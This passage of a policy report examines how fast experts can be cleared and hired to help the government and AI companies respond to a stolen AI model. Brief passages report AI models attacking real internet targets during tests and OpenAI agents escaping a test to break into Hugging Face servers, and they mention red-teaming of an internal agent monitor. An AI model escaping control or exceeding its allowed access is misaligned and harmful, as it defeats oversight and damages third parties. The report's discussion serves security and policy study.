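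A security officer at the department first looks for his record. The Department of Energy's *Reciprocity Checklist* (2013) shows that such an officer has traditionally asked whether the clearance is temporary, how old the investigation is, whether the department already knows something worrying about him, and, for a Q clearance, whether the first agency granted it with a waiver or conditions. If every answer is reassuring, the officer has until 8 December to accept the clearance.

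Suppose the engineer mentions that he has started working with a researcher in Germany since his last questionnaire. The officer may request his old file and check the new contact. The agency holding the file has ten business days to send it, which takes the case to 15 December. Even if the department then needs only five business days to finish, he cannot start until 22 December. The transfer would still officially count as five business days, because SEAD 7 excludes the time spent fetching the file and making extra checks.

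The department must also decide whether he is fit to work there, and SEAD 7 sets no deadline for that. His previous vetting may not help much, because the Central Verification System, the main database for agencies outside the War Department, cannot record a clearance decision and a suitability or fitness decision for the same person at the same time. Officials tend to record only the clearance. The database also omits the main duties of the person's old job, which the new agency needs to compare with those of the new job. If the laboratory belonged to Homeland Security, he would not need a Q clearance, but he would face the same two decisions.

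Access to intelligence material could add the longest delay. INSA's *Security Clearance Reciprocity*, a paper from about 2018 by an association of intelligence contractors and officials, found that polygraph testing often took several weeks or months. In some cases, the testing delayed an agency's acceptance of a contractor with a TS/SCI clearance by 12 to 18 months. The association's members lose money while their staff wait, so it had reason to pick striking examples. But even a six-week wait for the test would leave the engineer only about two and a half weeks of his assignment.

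Contractors also have trouble getting their staff nominated for SCI access. At a March 2026 meeting of the government and industry committee on industrial security, an industry representative complained that efforts to fix the military departments' nomination process had been stalled for more than a year (NISPPAC, 2026). ClearanceJobs reported that an open continuous-vetting alert can also delay a move.

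The laboratory may be able to get some help from the engineer sooner by inviting him as a visitor. For visits, coordination and exchanges of information, SEAD 7 requires agencies to accept the active clearance of anyone who currently has classified access elsewhere, however old the investigation, and forbids them to ask for updated information. The rule doesn't cover interim clearances, task forces, secondments or cases in which the new agency takes over as sponsor. The engineer could therefore attend a classified briefing on his first day and advise the team, but he would need the full transfer to join it. Excluding task forces is odd, because an emergency is when they are likely to need people most.

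### How fast can a transfer be?

DCSA has shown that the basic decision to accept another agency's clearance can be quick. Before January 2020, the decision took DCSA an average of 65 days. Its staff spent the first five months of 2020 looking for bottlenecks, and by August 2021 the average was two days, according to DCSA (2021). It was still about two days in April to June 2026, though that figure, from the Performance Accountability Council, covers only decisions within the War Department.

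Those are probably the easiest cases, because DCSA often has the file and the authority to decide. The council has no comparable figure for moves between departments, such as the engineer's. It plans to expand the measure once NBIS, DCSA's delayed computer system, can collect the data.

GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2024) examined how well transfers worked across the government. GAO reviewed ODNI's data for fiscal years 2019 to 2021, looked more closely at five agencies (including DCSA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the Drug Enforcement Administration) and surveyed 31 of the 83 agencies it had identified. All 31 answered, but they were not a representative sample.

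The auditors could not establish how often agencies accepted each other's clearances, because the data were too poor. ODNI first gave them fiscal 2019 figures from 16 agencies, then found more, bringing the total to 43. It had no complete list of the agencies that should report. DCSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency had not reported how often they refused a transfer or why. OPM's suitability figures counted duplicate requests for investigations instead of accepted transfers.

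The headline numbers from GAO's survey include agencies that said a problem arose "rarely", so the table separately shows those that had the problem at least sometimes.

| Problem | Agencies that ever met it | Agencies that met it sometimes, often or always |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete records | 28 of 31 | 19 |
| Inaccurate records | 26 of 31 | 8 |
| Slow replies from other agencies | 23 of 30 | 15 |
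| Other agencies declining to share information | 17 of 30 | 7 |
| Mistrust of other agencies' clearance processes | 17 of 31 | 5 |

This evidence suggests that missing records and slow replies cause more trouble than mistrust. Twenty-two agencies named incomplete and inaccurate information as their biggest difficulty. The survey may understate mistrust, though, because an agency that refuses a valid clearance out of mistrust is breaking the rules and may not want to admit it. ODNI inspectors had found agencies reinvestigating people or redoing adjudications before accepting their clearances.

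Officials disagreed about whether agencies should talk to each other about a transfer. Thirty of the 31 agencies said they did so at least occasionally, but a senior ODNI official told the auditors that calling the previous agency for clarification was not part of the process.

GAO also sent its survey to 600 contractors. Of the 109 respondents with recent experience of clearance transfers, 66 were satisfied with the process. But 40 of the 48 who answered a question about delays said agencies rarely or never told them what was happening. Without that information, a company cannot tell whether to wait for its engineer or send someone else.

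### Why agencies check again

An agency that accepts someone cleared elsewhere relies on another agency's risk assessment, and its own secrets are at risk if that assessment was wrong. One surveyed agency would not rely on agencies that grant TS/SCI access without requiring a polygraph result of "no significant response", meaning the examiner saw no notable physical reaction to the important questions. Another thought that agencies applied the common adjudicative guidelines inconsistently, which is very likely true given how much discretion adjudicators have.

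Circumstances also change, as they did when police arrested Aaron Alexis after the Navy had cleared him. And some jobs call for different checks. OPM officials gave GAO the example of a person with a criminal record who moves into law enforcement. Conduct that an agency could overlook in an office job might disqualify the person from law enforcement.

These are good reasons to ask what has changed and to check for risks specific to the new job, and SEAD 7 already allows both. The case for repeating an investigation that met the common standard is weaker. A repeat might occasionally catch something the first agency missed, but nobody can say how often without reliable data on refusals. In an emergency, the agency could use the visitor rule to let the engineer start work on a limited set of documents while it asks about the German researcher.

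### What has changed since 2024

GAO made eight recommendations, six to the Director of National Intelligence and two to OPM. It asked the director to check the quality of agencies' data, address the causes of mistrust, help agencies reach secure facilities, improve the records, clarify when agencies may consult each other and keep contractors informed of delays. It asked OPM to improve the records on suitability and make sure agencies shared them.

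OPM agreed with the two recommendations addressed to it. ODNI did not say whether it accepted the others, but the web page for GAO's *Federal Workforce* summarises a reply it sent in September 2024. ODNI argued that existing reform policies already amounted to a plan for building trust, and that sending contractors updates would burden agencies because there were so many requests. GAO answered that two agencies were already sending such updates.

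The intelligence agencies' clearance database, Scattered Castles, is accessible only from inside a SCIF, a room approved for handling sensitive compartmented information, and some agencies do not have one. ODNI pointed out that these agencies could ask the organisation that runs their investigations to look up the record. That seems more practical than providing every small agency with a SCIF, as long as that organisation answers promptly.

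On 14 July 2026, GAO wrote to William Pulte, then acting Director of National Intelligence, to press for action on open recommendations. The letter, *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), still lists better record systems for transfers and a procedure for checking agencies' data. In it, GAO also reported that ODNI had carried out 48 percent of the recommendations it received from GAO five years earlier, compared with 77 percent for the government as a whole.

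### Transfer of Trust and the shared records

The government's vetting reforms rename reciprocity "Transfer of Trust". It applies when a vetted person moves to another organisation at the same or a lower vetting level. It is meant to let the new organisation rely on the existing decision and on continuous vetting, with as few new steps as possible.

This depends on whether officials can find the decision. DCSA is therefore combining vetting records into a single database, the Low Side Repository ("low side" is government slang for less classified networks). The Performance Accountability Council had planned to close the gaps in the repository by May 2026 and add Transfer of Trust in June. In its report for April to June, the council instead expected DCSA to meet agencies' remaining needs, including Transfer of Trust, by September and spend the rest of the year fixing unexpected problems.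 An agency arranging a transfer in December 2026 should be ready to telephone for a missing record.

The council also wants agencies to reuse fingerprints and, by December 2026, to stop asking for a new form when a valid one is on file. SEAD 7 banned new questionnaires for ordinary clearance transfers eight years earlier, so the second goal suggests that some unnecessary requests have continued.

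New investigation standards may reduce mistrust between agencies. In April 2026, the FBI became the first organisation approved to conduct investigations under these standards. Once the other organisations are approved and every agency can see that another agency's files contain the same checks as its own, it will have less reason to repeat an investigation. AI companies have no shared vetting of this kind.

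The repository will probably help less with moves into intelligence work. ODNI officials told GAO that intelligence agencies did not plan to use NBIS, the system that supports the repository, because of security and technical problems. Those agencies' records would stay in Scattered Castles. Better databases also cannot shorten the wait for a polygraph examiner.

### Experts from allied countries

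A crisis team might also want a British or Canadian expert. SEAD 7 would not help, because it covers only decisions by US agencies. The United States has separate security agreements with both countries, under which each government protects the other's classified information and can vouch for its own cleared people.

Suppose a British government scientist holds Developed Vetting, the level Britain requires for regular, unsupervised access to its Top Secret material. The British government can confirm this in a formal security assurance, which a US agency normally relies on without investigating her itself. But she does not receive a US clearance, and American officials must still decide whether each piece of evidence may go to Britain. They can share a document marked for release to Britain, but they can't share one marked NOFORN ("not releasable to foreign nationals") unless the office that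 controls it agrees to change the marking. Information about nuclear weapons has its own rules and agreements.

The assurance is only as reliable as the vetting behind it, as the Klaus Fuchs case showed. But an American investigation of a British scientist would still depend heavily on British records and witnesses, so repeating the vetting might gain little.

A British academic without a clearance would have to go through vetting at home first, and an agreement between governments does not shorten that. If the academic is already cleared, it may be easier to send releasable evidence to London for her to study. She could begin as soon as the two governments agreed on what to share, without waiting for an American agency to give her access to its buildings and computers.

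## What else can keep an expert out when clearance is quick?

Some AI experts could not get a US clearance even if vetting were fast, mainly because they are not US citizens. Others could get one within weeks but still be unable to start because the agency has not finished hiring them, their company shares create a conflict of interest, or no approved computer can run the stolen model. Once an agency relies on interim clearances, hiring experts or getting equipment can easily take longer than vetting.

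### Experts who are not US citizens

Suppose the university researcher recommends a colleague who knows the stolen model's design even better than she does. He is a Canadian who has lived in California for eight years. He can't hold a US clearance at any level, and a green card would not change that.

One narrow exception, the Limited Access Authorization, lets a non-citizen see specified classified information for a single project. Under the industrial security rule in the eCFR, the government may grant one only in rare cases, when a contract urgently needs the person's unusual expertise and no cleared or clearable citizen is readily available. The authorization goes no higher than Secret and excludes intelligence, communications security material, information about nuclear weapons, and anything US officials have not approved for release to the person's own country. The Canadian might be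 allowed to read a Secret technical report on the theft, but not the thieves' intercepted messages, and a Chinese citizen could probably read almost nothing.

The steps also have to happen largely one after another. According to DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*, the contractor must first get either an export licence or a written decision that the information may be disclosed to the expert. A senior official responsible for the contract then endorses the application, and the expert can fill in the long questionnaire only after DCSA approves it. He then needs an investigation as deep as one for a Top Secret clearance, even though he will see nothing above Secret.

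Those investigations averaged 82 days in the spring of 2026, and non-citizens can't get temporary access while they wait. A two-month assignment would end before he could start. The authorization could work for a longer project, or for an emergency that arose during a project he had already joined.

The 1995 order on classified access allows similar limited access for non-citizens whom an agency employs directly, but only if investigators can properly check the previous ten years of their lives. This could exclude a recent arrival from a country that won't cooperate with the check. For unclassified work, the Institute for Law & AI points to a rule that lets agencies hire non-citizens when they can't find a qualified citizen.

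### How many researchers the citizenship rule excludes

There seems to be no good count of AI researchers in the United States who are not citizens. The figures people usually quote measure other things, such as where researchers studied or were born.

Non-citizens received 59 percent of the AI-related doctorates that US institutions awarded in 2022, according to a White House figure cited by the Institute for Law & AI. This is a rough guide to the share of AI experts in the US who are non-citizens, since some of those graduates will have left the country and others may have become citizens.

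*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) used first degrees as a rough guide to origin for a sample of 675 researchers with papers at the 2019 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of those working at US institutions, 31 percent earned their first degree in the United States and 27 percent in China. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (2026) applied the same measure to more than 10,000 authors from the 2025 conference. Among those working in the United States, the share with Chinese first degrees had risen by 4 percentage points since 2022.

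An agency can't tell from a first degree earned in Beijing whether someone is a US citizen. Sheehan and Zhuang found that 87 of the 100 Chinese-origin researchers who were at US institutions in 2019 were still at US institutions six years later. Some of them have probably become citizens by now, but Sheehan and Zhuang did not look at citizenship.

Figures on birthplace have the same problem, because immigrants who have become citizens can hold clearances like other citizens. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, notes that only two of the eight researchers who introduced the Transformer, the design behind most current AI models, are US-born. It also reports that 60 percent of the US companies on a Forbes list of promising AI start-ups had at least one immigrant co-founder.

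The citizenship rule excluded most new AI doctorates in 2022. It probably excludes a smaller share of senior researchers, who have had more time to become citizens. Some eligible researchers may also choose not to apply. Sheehan and Zhuang cite a 2021 survey in which 42 percent of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them. Researchers who feel this way may not volunteer for an investigation into their families.

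### Drugs, relatives and foreign money

Federal law bars agencies from clearing anyone who currently uses illegal drugs, including recreational marijuana even in states that permit it. Adjudicators use their judgement about past use under SEAD 4, the common adjudicative guidelines, and a signed promise to abstain can help.

Experts told the Institute for Law & AI that some agencies tolerate almost no past drug use, while others discount it after several years. Agencies can sometimes grant a waiver to someone they badly need, but they seem to decide case by case, without consistent standards even within one agency. If the researcher took psychedelic mushrooms in 2024, her chances of clearance could depend on which agency called her. Even a tolerant agency might refuse her an interim clearance and make her wait for the full decision.

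The institute recommends uniform rules and shorter look-back periods. It expects the current standards to deter people in places like Silicon Valley, where it believes drug use is more common. Far fewer of the 2017 contractor refusals involved drugs than debt, but that count excludes people who never applied.

Foreign relatives are a harder problem because the researcher can't do anything about them. SEAD 4 does not disqualify people merely for having family abroad or dual citizenship. The risk of foreign pressure depends on the country, the relative's job and how close the relative is to the researcher. A retired mother in Toronto would rarely matter much, but a brother at a Chinese state laboratory might be enough for a refusal, even if he and the researcher seldom speak.

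Foreign funding is easier to fix. The guideline on outside activities covers paid or voluntary work for a foreign government or organisation, so she would have to report a visiting professorship in Singapore. But she could resign from it, and under SEAD 4 it counts in applicants' favour if they give up an activity once they learn that it conflicts with their security duties. The Institute for Law & AI found that agencies can reach different results on foreign ties under the same guidelines, as they can on drugs.

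### Ways to hire someone quickly

The agency also needs a legal way to bring the researcher in. The Institute for Law & AI compared the routes best suited to short assignments.

| Route | Who can use it | Time to arrange | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Staff of universities, non-profits and federally funded research centres | Usually 3 to 6 months, sometimes a year | Excludes for-profit companies and independent researchers |
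| Expert or consultant appointment | Anyone | Could be short, but internal reviews can slow it | Cannot do regular employees' work or cover staff shortages |
| Schedule A, critical hiring need | Anyone | Possibly days or a couple of weeks | 60 days in any 12 months |
| Schedule A, university faculty | Faculty of accredited colleges and universities | Weeks or months | 130 working days a year |
| Order under an existing contract | Staff of companies with a suitable contract | Weeks, or up to two months | Cannot take the government's decisions or direct its employees |

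**Loans** under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act let a university researcher work for a federal agency while the university keeps paying her or splits the cost with the agency. She must have worked at the university for at least 90 days. The two institutions have to negotiate an agreement, and the university can end it at any time. It might do so in a crisis, when its own need for AI experts could be greatest. The Act doesn't cover companies, which is a bigger limit because it rules out staff at developers such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Pentagon has a separate exchange programme for people from the private sector. In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026), Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood want Congress to extend that programme to other agencies.

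**Expert and consultant appointments** are open to company staff. Consultants can waive their government pay, and if they do, their employer may keep paying their salary. People who work only when needed can keep their appointments indefinitely. But the agency can't use these appointments for work that its regular employees do. If it already has a small team studying stolen models, its lawyers may object to hiring the researcher to join it.

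**Schedule A** is a set of exceptions to normal competitive hiring. The exception for critical needs avoids this objection because an agency can use it just to add people for work it already does. It is probably the fastest way to hire the researcher, though the institute's estimate of days or a couple of weeks is a judgement of what is possible, not a measured average. The appointment lasts 30 days and can be extended once for another 30. If the agency hires her on 1 December and she gets an interim clearance on 25 December, she will have used 24 of her 60 days before she can see classified material. If she is a faculty member, the exception for academics would give her more time.

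**Contractors** can start quickly if the right contract already exists. Setting up a new one normally takes months, and choosing a vendor can take up to two years. In urgent cases, an agency can skip open competition, and work can continue even if a rival company protests. Contractors can advise and build things, but officials have to make the decisions, so the agency needs some AI experts of its own who can judge the advice.

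### Company shares and the 130-day limit

An agency that hires the researcher directly can usually make her a Special Government Employee, whichever hiring method it uses. Before she starts, the agency must estimate in good faith that she will work no more than 130 days in a 365-day period. If the work unexpectedly runs over, she keeps the status for the rest of that period. The main advantage is that she can draw her normal university salary while the government pays her too. Regular federal employees may not take outside pay for their government work.

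The status relaxes some conflict-of-interest rules but not the most important one. It is a crime for any federal employee to participate personally and substantially in a particular matter that would directly and predictably affect her own finances. The financial interests of her spouse and her outside employer count as hers.

Conflict-of-interest rules cause the most trouble for people from AI companies, who often receive part of their pay in shares. Suppose an agency investigating the theft of a model wants an engineer from a competitor of the company it was stolen from. He can't sell his shares in his employer for another two years, but government ethics officials treat them as a financial interest from the day he receives them. Those shares might rise if the investigation forces the other company to withdraw its product, so the agency's lawyers may keep him off that part of the work or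 look for a waiver.

Few people would sell a large holding for two months of public service. An expert's employer could release the shares early so that the expert could sell them. For a regular government employee, this might count as illegal outside pay, but Special Government Employees are exempt from that rule.

Staff of the company that lost the model have the most useful knowledge, but also the clearest conflict of interest. The agency may not need to hire them, since they can answer investigators' questions as employees of the victim.

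The rules can also apply after people leave government. Former employees may never represent anyone before the government on a specific matter in which they took a substantial part. MIT's lawyers go further and advise staff that they can't work on the same matter when they return to the university, though the Institute for Law & AI suggests this reading may be overcautious. If the researcher's university took the same view as MIT, she might have to choose between helping the agency and continuing a related project.

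These personal rules largely don't apply to contractors, which can make them quicker to bring in. But the agency then has to deal with conflicts of interest through the contract, which is a weaker deterrent than a criminal law.

### Secure rooms and computers

The researcher can read intelligence material only in a SCIF, so the agency needs one with a free desk. A new one would not be ready in time. Industry representatives complained in March 2026 that official approval of secure facilities was taking 12 to 18 months, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026). Since January 2026, contractors have been able to approve their own rooms for open storage of classified material, which should help with work that does not involve SCI.

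An AI company that wants to do classified work itself also needs a facility clearance. Under the rule in the eCFR, it can't apply for one itself, so a government agency or an approved contractor has to sponsor it. Its senior manager, security officer and insider-threat official all need personal clearances. The government also examines foreign ownership and influence, which could be a problem for AI companies that have taken money from foreign state funds. At the March meeting, an industry representative complained that one broad question about agreements with foreigners takes companies months to answer.

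The government can vet a company and its staff at the same time. An agency can also ask for a narrower approval that covers a single contract, if it explains the compelling need and formally accepts the risk. The agency might find it simpler to hire the engineer directly as a consultant, since its own consultants fall outside these rules. An approved contractor could also hire him as a consultant, but he would normally have to read classified material on the contractor's premises.

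The hardest obstacle may be a shortage of computers for classified AI work. Salvador and colleagues report that US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East, acquired 28 Nvidia H100 chips for such work in 2025. Its chief data officer knew of nothing comparable on the Defense Department's classified networks. That year, companies were building commercial data centres with tens or hundreds of thousands of such chips.

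By a rough calculation, the team could load the stolen model onto 28 chips and ask it questions. The chips have 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 2,240 in total, and a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. The team could not retrain the whole model by standard methods, which need roughly 16 bytes per parameter, or 16,000 gigabytes. It also could not run hundreds of copies at once to see how well they attack a network together.

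Salvador and colleagues work for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that wants the government to build far more classified computing. Their example leaves out the Energy Department, which has a supercomputer for classified nuclear weapons work, El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. El Capitan has more than 44,000 chips that can run AI models. Borrowing part of it would interrupt the weapons work, and engineers might need time to adapt the model to different chips. If officials did not classify the tests, the team could use a commercial data centre instead.

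A new classified system also needs official authorisation. For contractors' systems, this took DCSA an average of 64 days in early 2026, according to the Information Security Oversight Office. A pilot programme lets universities and small contractors do Secret and Top Secret work on a provider's approved systems instead of building their own. This could help the researcher's university if it joined before an emergency.

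The last steps are small but can still take days. The researcher needs a badge, a classified account and a terminal, and for SCI she needs a further approval and briefing. An Air Force pilot program cut the processing time for contractors' SCI approvals by 60 to 80 percent, which suggests much of the usual wait is avoidable. Equipment rules can also restrict access in odd ways. Some contractors who work inside agencies use portable kits to reach the military's Secret network from home, but in March the rules still barred those kits from ordinary offices inside approved company buildings.

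### Which step takes longest?

The agency has to pick the researcher and define her job before it can sponsor her. After that, vetting, hiring, the ethics review and any work on rooms and computers can run in parallel. She can sign the secrecy agreement, attend the briefing and open a classified account only after a favourable decision. Her wait is therefore roughly:

wait = longest of (hiring, vetting, rooms and computers) + final steps

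The table assumes two weeks for a fast appointment, including the ethics review, and three days for the final steps. The other figures are the averages and ranges given earlier. For loans and new secure rooms, the table uses the lower end of the range.

| Situation | Hiring (days) | Vetting (days) | Rooms and computers (days) | Total wait (days) | Longest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer waits for a full Top Secret clearance | 14 | 146 | Ready | 149 | Vetting |
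| Newcomer gets an interim clearance | 14 | 24 | Ready | 27 | Vetting |
| Expert already cleared at another agency | 14 | 7 | Ready | 17 | Hiring |
| University lends a newcomer, who gets an interim clearance | 90 | 24 | Ready | 93 | Hiring |
| Newcomer gets an interim clearance but needs a new classified system | 14 | 24 | 64 | 67 | Computers |
| Newcomer waits for a full clearance and a new secure room | 14 | 146 | 365 | 368 | Secure room |

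If the researcher needs a new classified system, an interim clearance saves her only 82 days instead of 122, because she still has to wait for the system. If she needs a new secure room, the interim clearance saves no time. Even if an agency could clear her overnight, it would also have to speed up hiring to bring her in within two weeks.

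## How do AI companies vet people and guard secrets?

AI companies vet people under their own rules and publish very little about the process. OpenAI says it screens its staff, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all say they limit who can access their models' weights. None of the four publishes how long vetting takes or how many people fail. A company can probably admit an outsider much faster than a federal agency can, because it rarely needs anyone else's approval, but it can end that person's access the same day.

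Suppose the company that lost the AI model wants the university researcher's help too. She doesn't need a security clearance to examine the company's own computers and files, unless they contain classified information. The citizenship rule doesn't apply either, so her Canadian colleague could join her if his visa allowed it. But both would see secrets that rival companies and foreign governments would pay a great deal for.

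### What the four companies disclose

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company publishes to meet Californian and European rules, contains the plainest statement about vetting. According to it, OpenAI screens employees and contractors, trains them regularly, and monitors its systems for unusual activity that could reveal an insider threat. Its controls on the weights of unreleased models include approval by more than one person and detailed logs. The document does not explain what the screening covers, or whether people who work near the weights are screened more thoroughly than others.

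OpenAI also divides information into compartments. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that staff working on one unreleased model had to check that a colleague was inside the project's "tent" before discussing it in shared office space. This resembles the government's need-to-know rule, except that a manager can presumably add someone to a project within minutes.

Anthropic publishes more about its technical controls than about its people. Its 186-page August 2026 Risk Report lists ten protections for model weights, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is. They include two-person approval for access to weights, hardware security keys, and a fresh login every hour for powerful cloud accounts. Anthropic redacted its caveats about six of the ten and did not reveal which six.

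Another of the ten is a limit on how fast data can leave the company's systems. If the limit were 10 megabits per second, a thief would need more than nine days to copy out a 1,000-gigabyte model, which would give the security team time to notice. Anthropic's actual limit is not public.

Anthropic seems fairly open with its own staff about safety matters. When it redacted parts of a risk report in early 2026, it let its technical employees in general read the full text. An outside expert who joined the staff might therefore learn a lot quickly, though this is not evidence of how the company handles its most valuable research.

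Google DeepMind and Meta disclose less about how they vet staff. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, found provisions on securing model weights in 11 of the company policies it covered. Google DeepMind's framework, as revised in 2025, recommends stronger security for models with more dangerous capabilities. Meta's 2025 framework restricts the most dangerous models to a small number of experts. Neither company explains in its framework how it vets people with access to its models or how long vetting takes.

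Ordinary commercial background checks in the United States often take from a few days to two weeks. The researcher's check might take about as long, though AI companies could well do more checking for sensitive posts. They also have fewer powers than DCSA. A private employer needs her written consent to buy a background report, and it normally can't search the FBI's files or the indexes of the intelligence agencies. It can call her former employers, but they may confirm only her job title and dates of employment.

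### What has changed since RAND's 2024 report

In 2024, Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which described 38 ways to steal a company's models. They set out five levels of security, from one that would stop amateurs to one that would stop most top-priority operations by the most capable governments. Their first recommendations included keeping the weights on a small number of controlled systems, letting fewer people reach them, and setting up programmes against insider threats.

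Anthropic had already argued in 2023 that nobody should have permanent access to critical systems, and that staff should have to ask a co-worker for temporary access and give a business reason. Google DeepMind later used RAND's security levels in its own framework. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it strengthened the protection of the model's weights against attackers who don't work for governments.

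The European Union's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out security measures for the companies that sign it, including vetting. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed in 2025, but Meta refused. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists four requirements in the code on insider threats, the first of which is background checks on employees and contractors who have or might get access to model weights. The code sets no common standard for passing the check, so a signatory could meet this requirement with a search of criminal records or with something much closer to a government investigation.

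California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic says its framework covers how it protects model weights. The law has made companies disclose more, but a company can comply without publishing the details of its vetting.

The hardest problem in the RAND report remains unsolved. Anthropic's current protections are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or the most advanced government attackers, according to rud.is's account of the company's August 2026 report. Anthropic also says that no leading AI developer can yet stop such governments. A 2025 version of its policy defined a sophisticated insider as an employee who had lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who could request temporary access. An outside expert given that access in an emergency would pose much the same risk.

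Approval by two people reduces the risk considerably. Suppose 100 people can reach the weights and, as in the earlier comparison of risk and delay, one person in 1,000 is harmful:

chance that at least one is harmful = 1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 9.5%

If no one can get the weights alone, a thief needs an accomplice. The chance that the group includes at least two harmful people is about 0.5 percent. Adding 20 outside experts in a crisis would raise that chance to 0.7 percent, and the chance of at least one harmful person to 11.3 percent. So a company with a working two-person rule can add outsiders at fairly little extra risk. The calculation assumes that honest colleagues read each request properly, which tired people may not do in the second week of an emergency.

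A company can also reassign its own staff in an emergency. In April 2026, Anthropic decided that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights. Most teams had met their goals by early summer. These engineers had already passed the company's checks, so there was little or no vetting delay. A smaller company, or one that lacked the necessary expertise, would still need outsiders.

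### The contractors whom Anthropic did not vet

AI companies employ many people indirectly, through vendors that supply workers to write questions for models and rate the answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 such workers used Anthropic's models without the filters that normally block help with biological weapons. Only the vendors had vetted them. Anthropic later admitted that many vendors' checks were too weak to stop even the less sophisticated people its safeguards were designed to block, and that someone with hostile aims could probably have got a job at a vendor.

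Anthropic used a model to search the conversations, and staff read the 62 suspicious ones that were not part of deliberate testing. They found no clear misuse. In a separate case in April 2026, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets software use a model. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Nobody took any model weights, and the company contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day.

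A company that needed 200 extra people for a crisis might turn to the same kind of vendor, because that is how it usually adds people quickly. It would be relying on checks that it had not done and might not have inspected. The vendors' workers could use the models but not copy them, which probably limited the damage. An emergency team might need more access.

### How outsiders get in

The researcher could enter by any of five routes. Companies seldom publish the contracts, so the table shows the usual terms, which vary.

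| Route | What the outsider signs | What she may publish | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | An employment contract and a confidentiality agreement | What the company approves | Either side, normally at any time |
| Contracting | A contract with the company or its vendor, with secrecy terms | Usually nothing without permission | The company or the vendor |
| Evaluation agreement | A non-disclosure agreement and often security commitments | What the agreement allows, sometimes after company review | Either side, under the agreement |
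| Research access | Terms of use, sometimes with an application | Usually her own findings | The company |
| Identity-checked access | Terms of use, with proof of who she is | Usually her own findings, with limits on dangerous details | The company |

Employment gives an academic researcher the most access, but her university would have to release her, and she may have to assign any inventions to the company. Contracting lets her keep her university job if the university agrees, and the company can limit her to one project. In either case, she may leave with knowledge she can't use in her own research, and her students may find this restriction harder to accept than she does.

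**Evaluation agreements** are the best existing model for emergency help from outside. A METR employee spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking the system that Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, and found several new weaknesses. For an earlier risk report, Anthropic (2025) let METR read all the redacted text and asked it to comment on the redactions. This check is useful because an outsider can tell the public whether a company has hidden something important without revealing it.

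The contract determines how independent outside evaluations can be. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed approval from OpenAI's legal and communications staff before publishing. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, seems to have more freedom. In August 2026, it reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attacked real targets on the internet during a test, and Anthropic said later that month that it had not yet reviewed the transcripts.

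European rules may create more of these agreements. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* requires companies that sign it to have independent outsiders evaluate their models. They can skip this if the model is similarly safe to one that already complies, or if they can't appoint a qualified evaluator. A company could try to use the second exemption in a crisis if all the qualified evaluators are busy. Under OpenAI's own framework, the company "may" consult outside experts.

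Evaluators can also lose access during an emergency. After Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into real computer systems during tests, it paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models. Before the evaluations resumed, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests such models with weaker safeguards to commit to new practices. By default, testers must keep the model away from the internet, have it try to escape from the test environment under close supervision, and monitor each run as it happens. In September, Anthropic described these practices as requirements for partners to meet before they start. An established testing organisation might meet them in days, but a university group could need weeks to build a suitable environment.

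**Research access** usually means free or cheap use of models that the public can also buy. It's quick to arrange. If the company had already released the stolen model, the researcher could study how it behaves, but she would not see the weights, the training data or the records of the break-in.

**Identity-checked access** lets selected people use models that a company considers too dangerous to offer to everyone. Mythos 5 is available only by invitation, through Anthropic's project with other organisations to secure important software. OpenAI has a programme for cyber defenders who prove their identity. An identity check can take minutes, but it confirms only who someone is. The company still has to decide whether to trust that person, and it can withdraw access if their use looks suspicious.

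These arrangements can work quickly when the parties already know each other. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, which published a detailed report in late August. At the average pace, a contractor's employee who applied for a Secret clearance in July would have waited until the following January or February to receive it.

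### Why companies are cautious

The best-documented insider theft of AI secrets was by Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. He joined in 2019 and began copying files in 2022, according to prosecutors. He pasted information into a notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files, and uploaded them to a personal account. While he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building so that he appeared to be at work. He took thousands of pages, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages dealt mainly with the chips and software in Google's AI data centres.

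A jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, a judge upheld the trade-secret convictions but acquitted him of espionage (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The judge found that the evidence did not prove he had meant to work with the Chinese government. The judge also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

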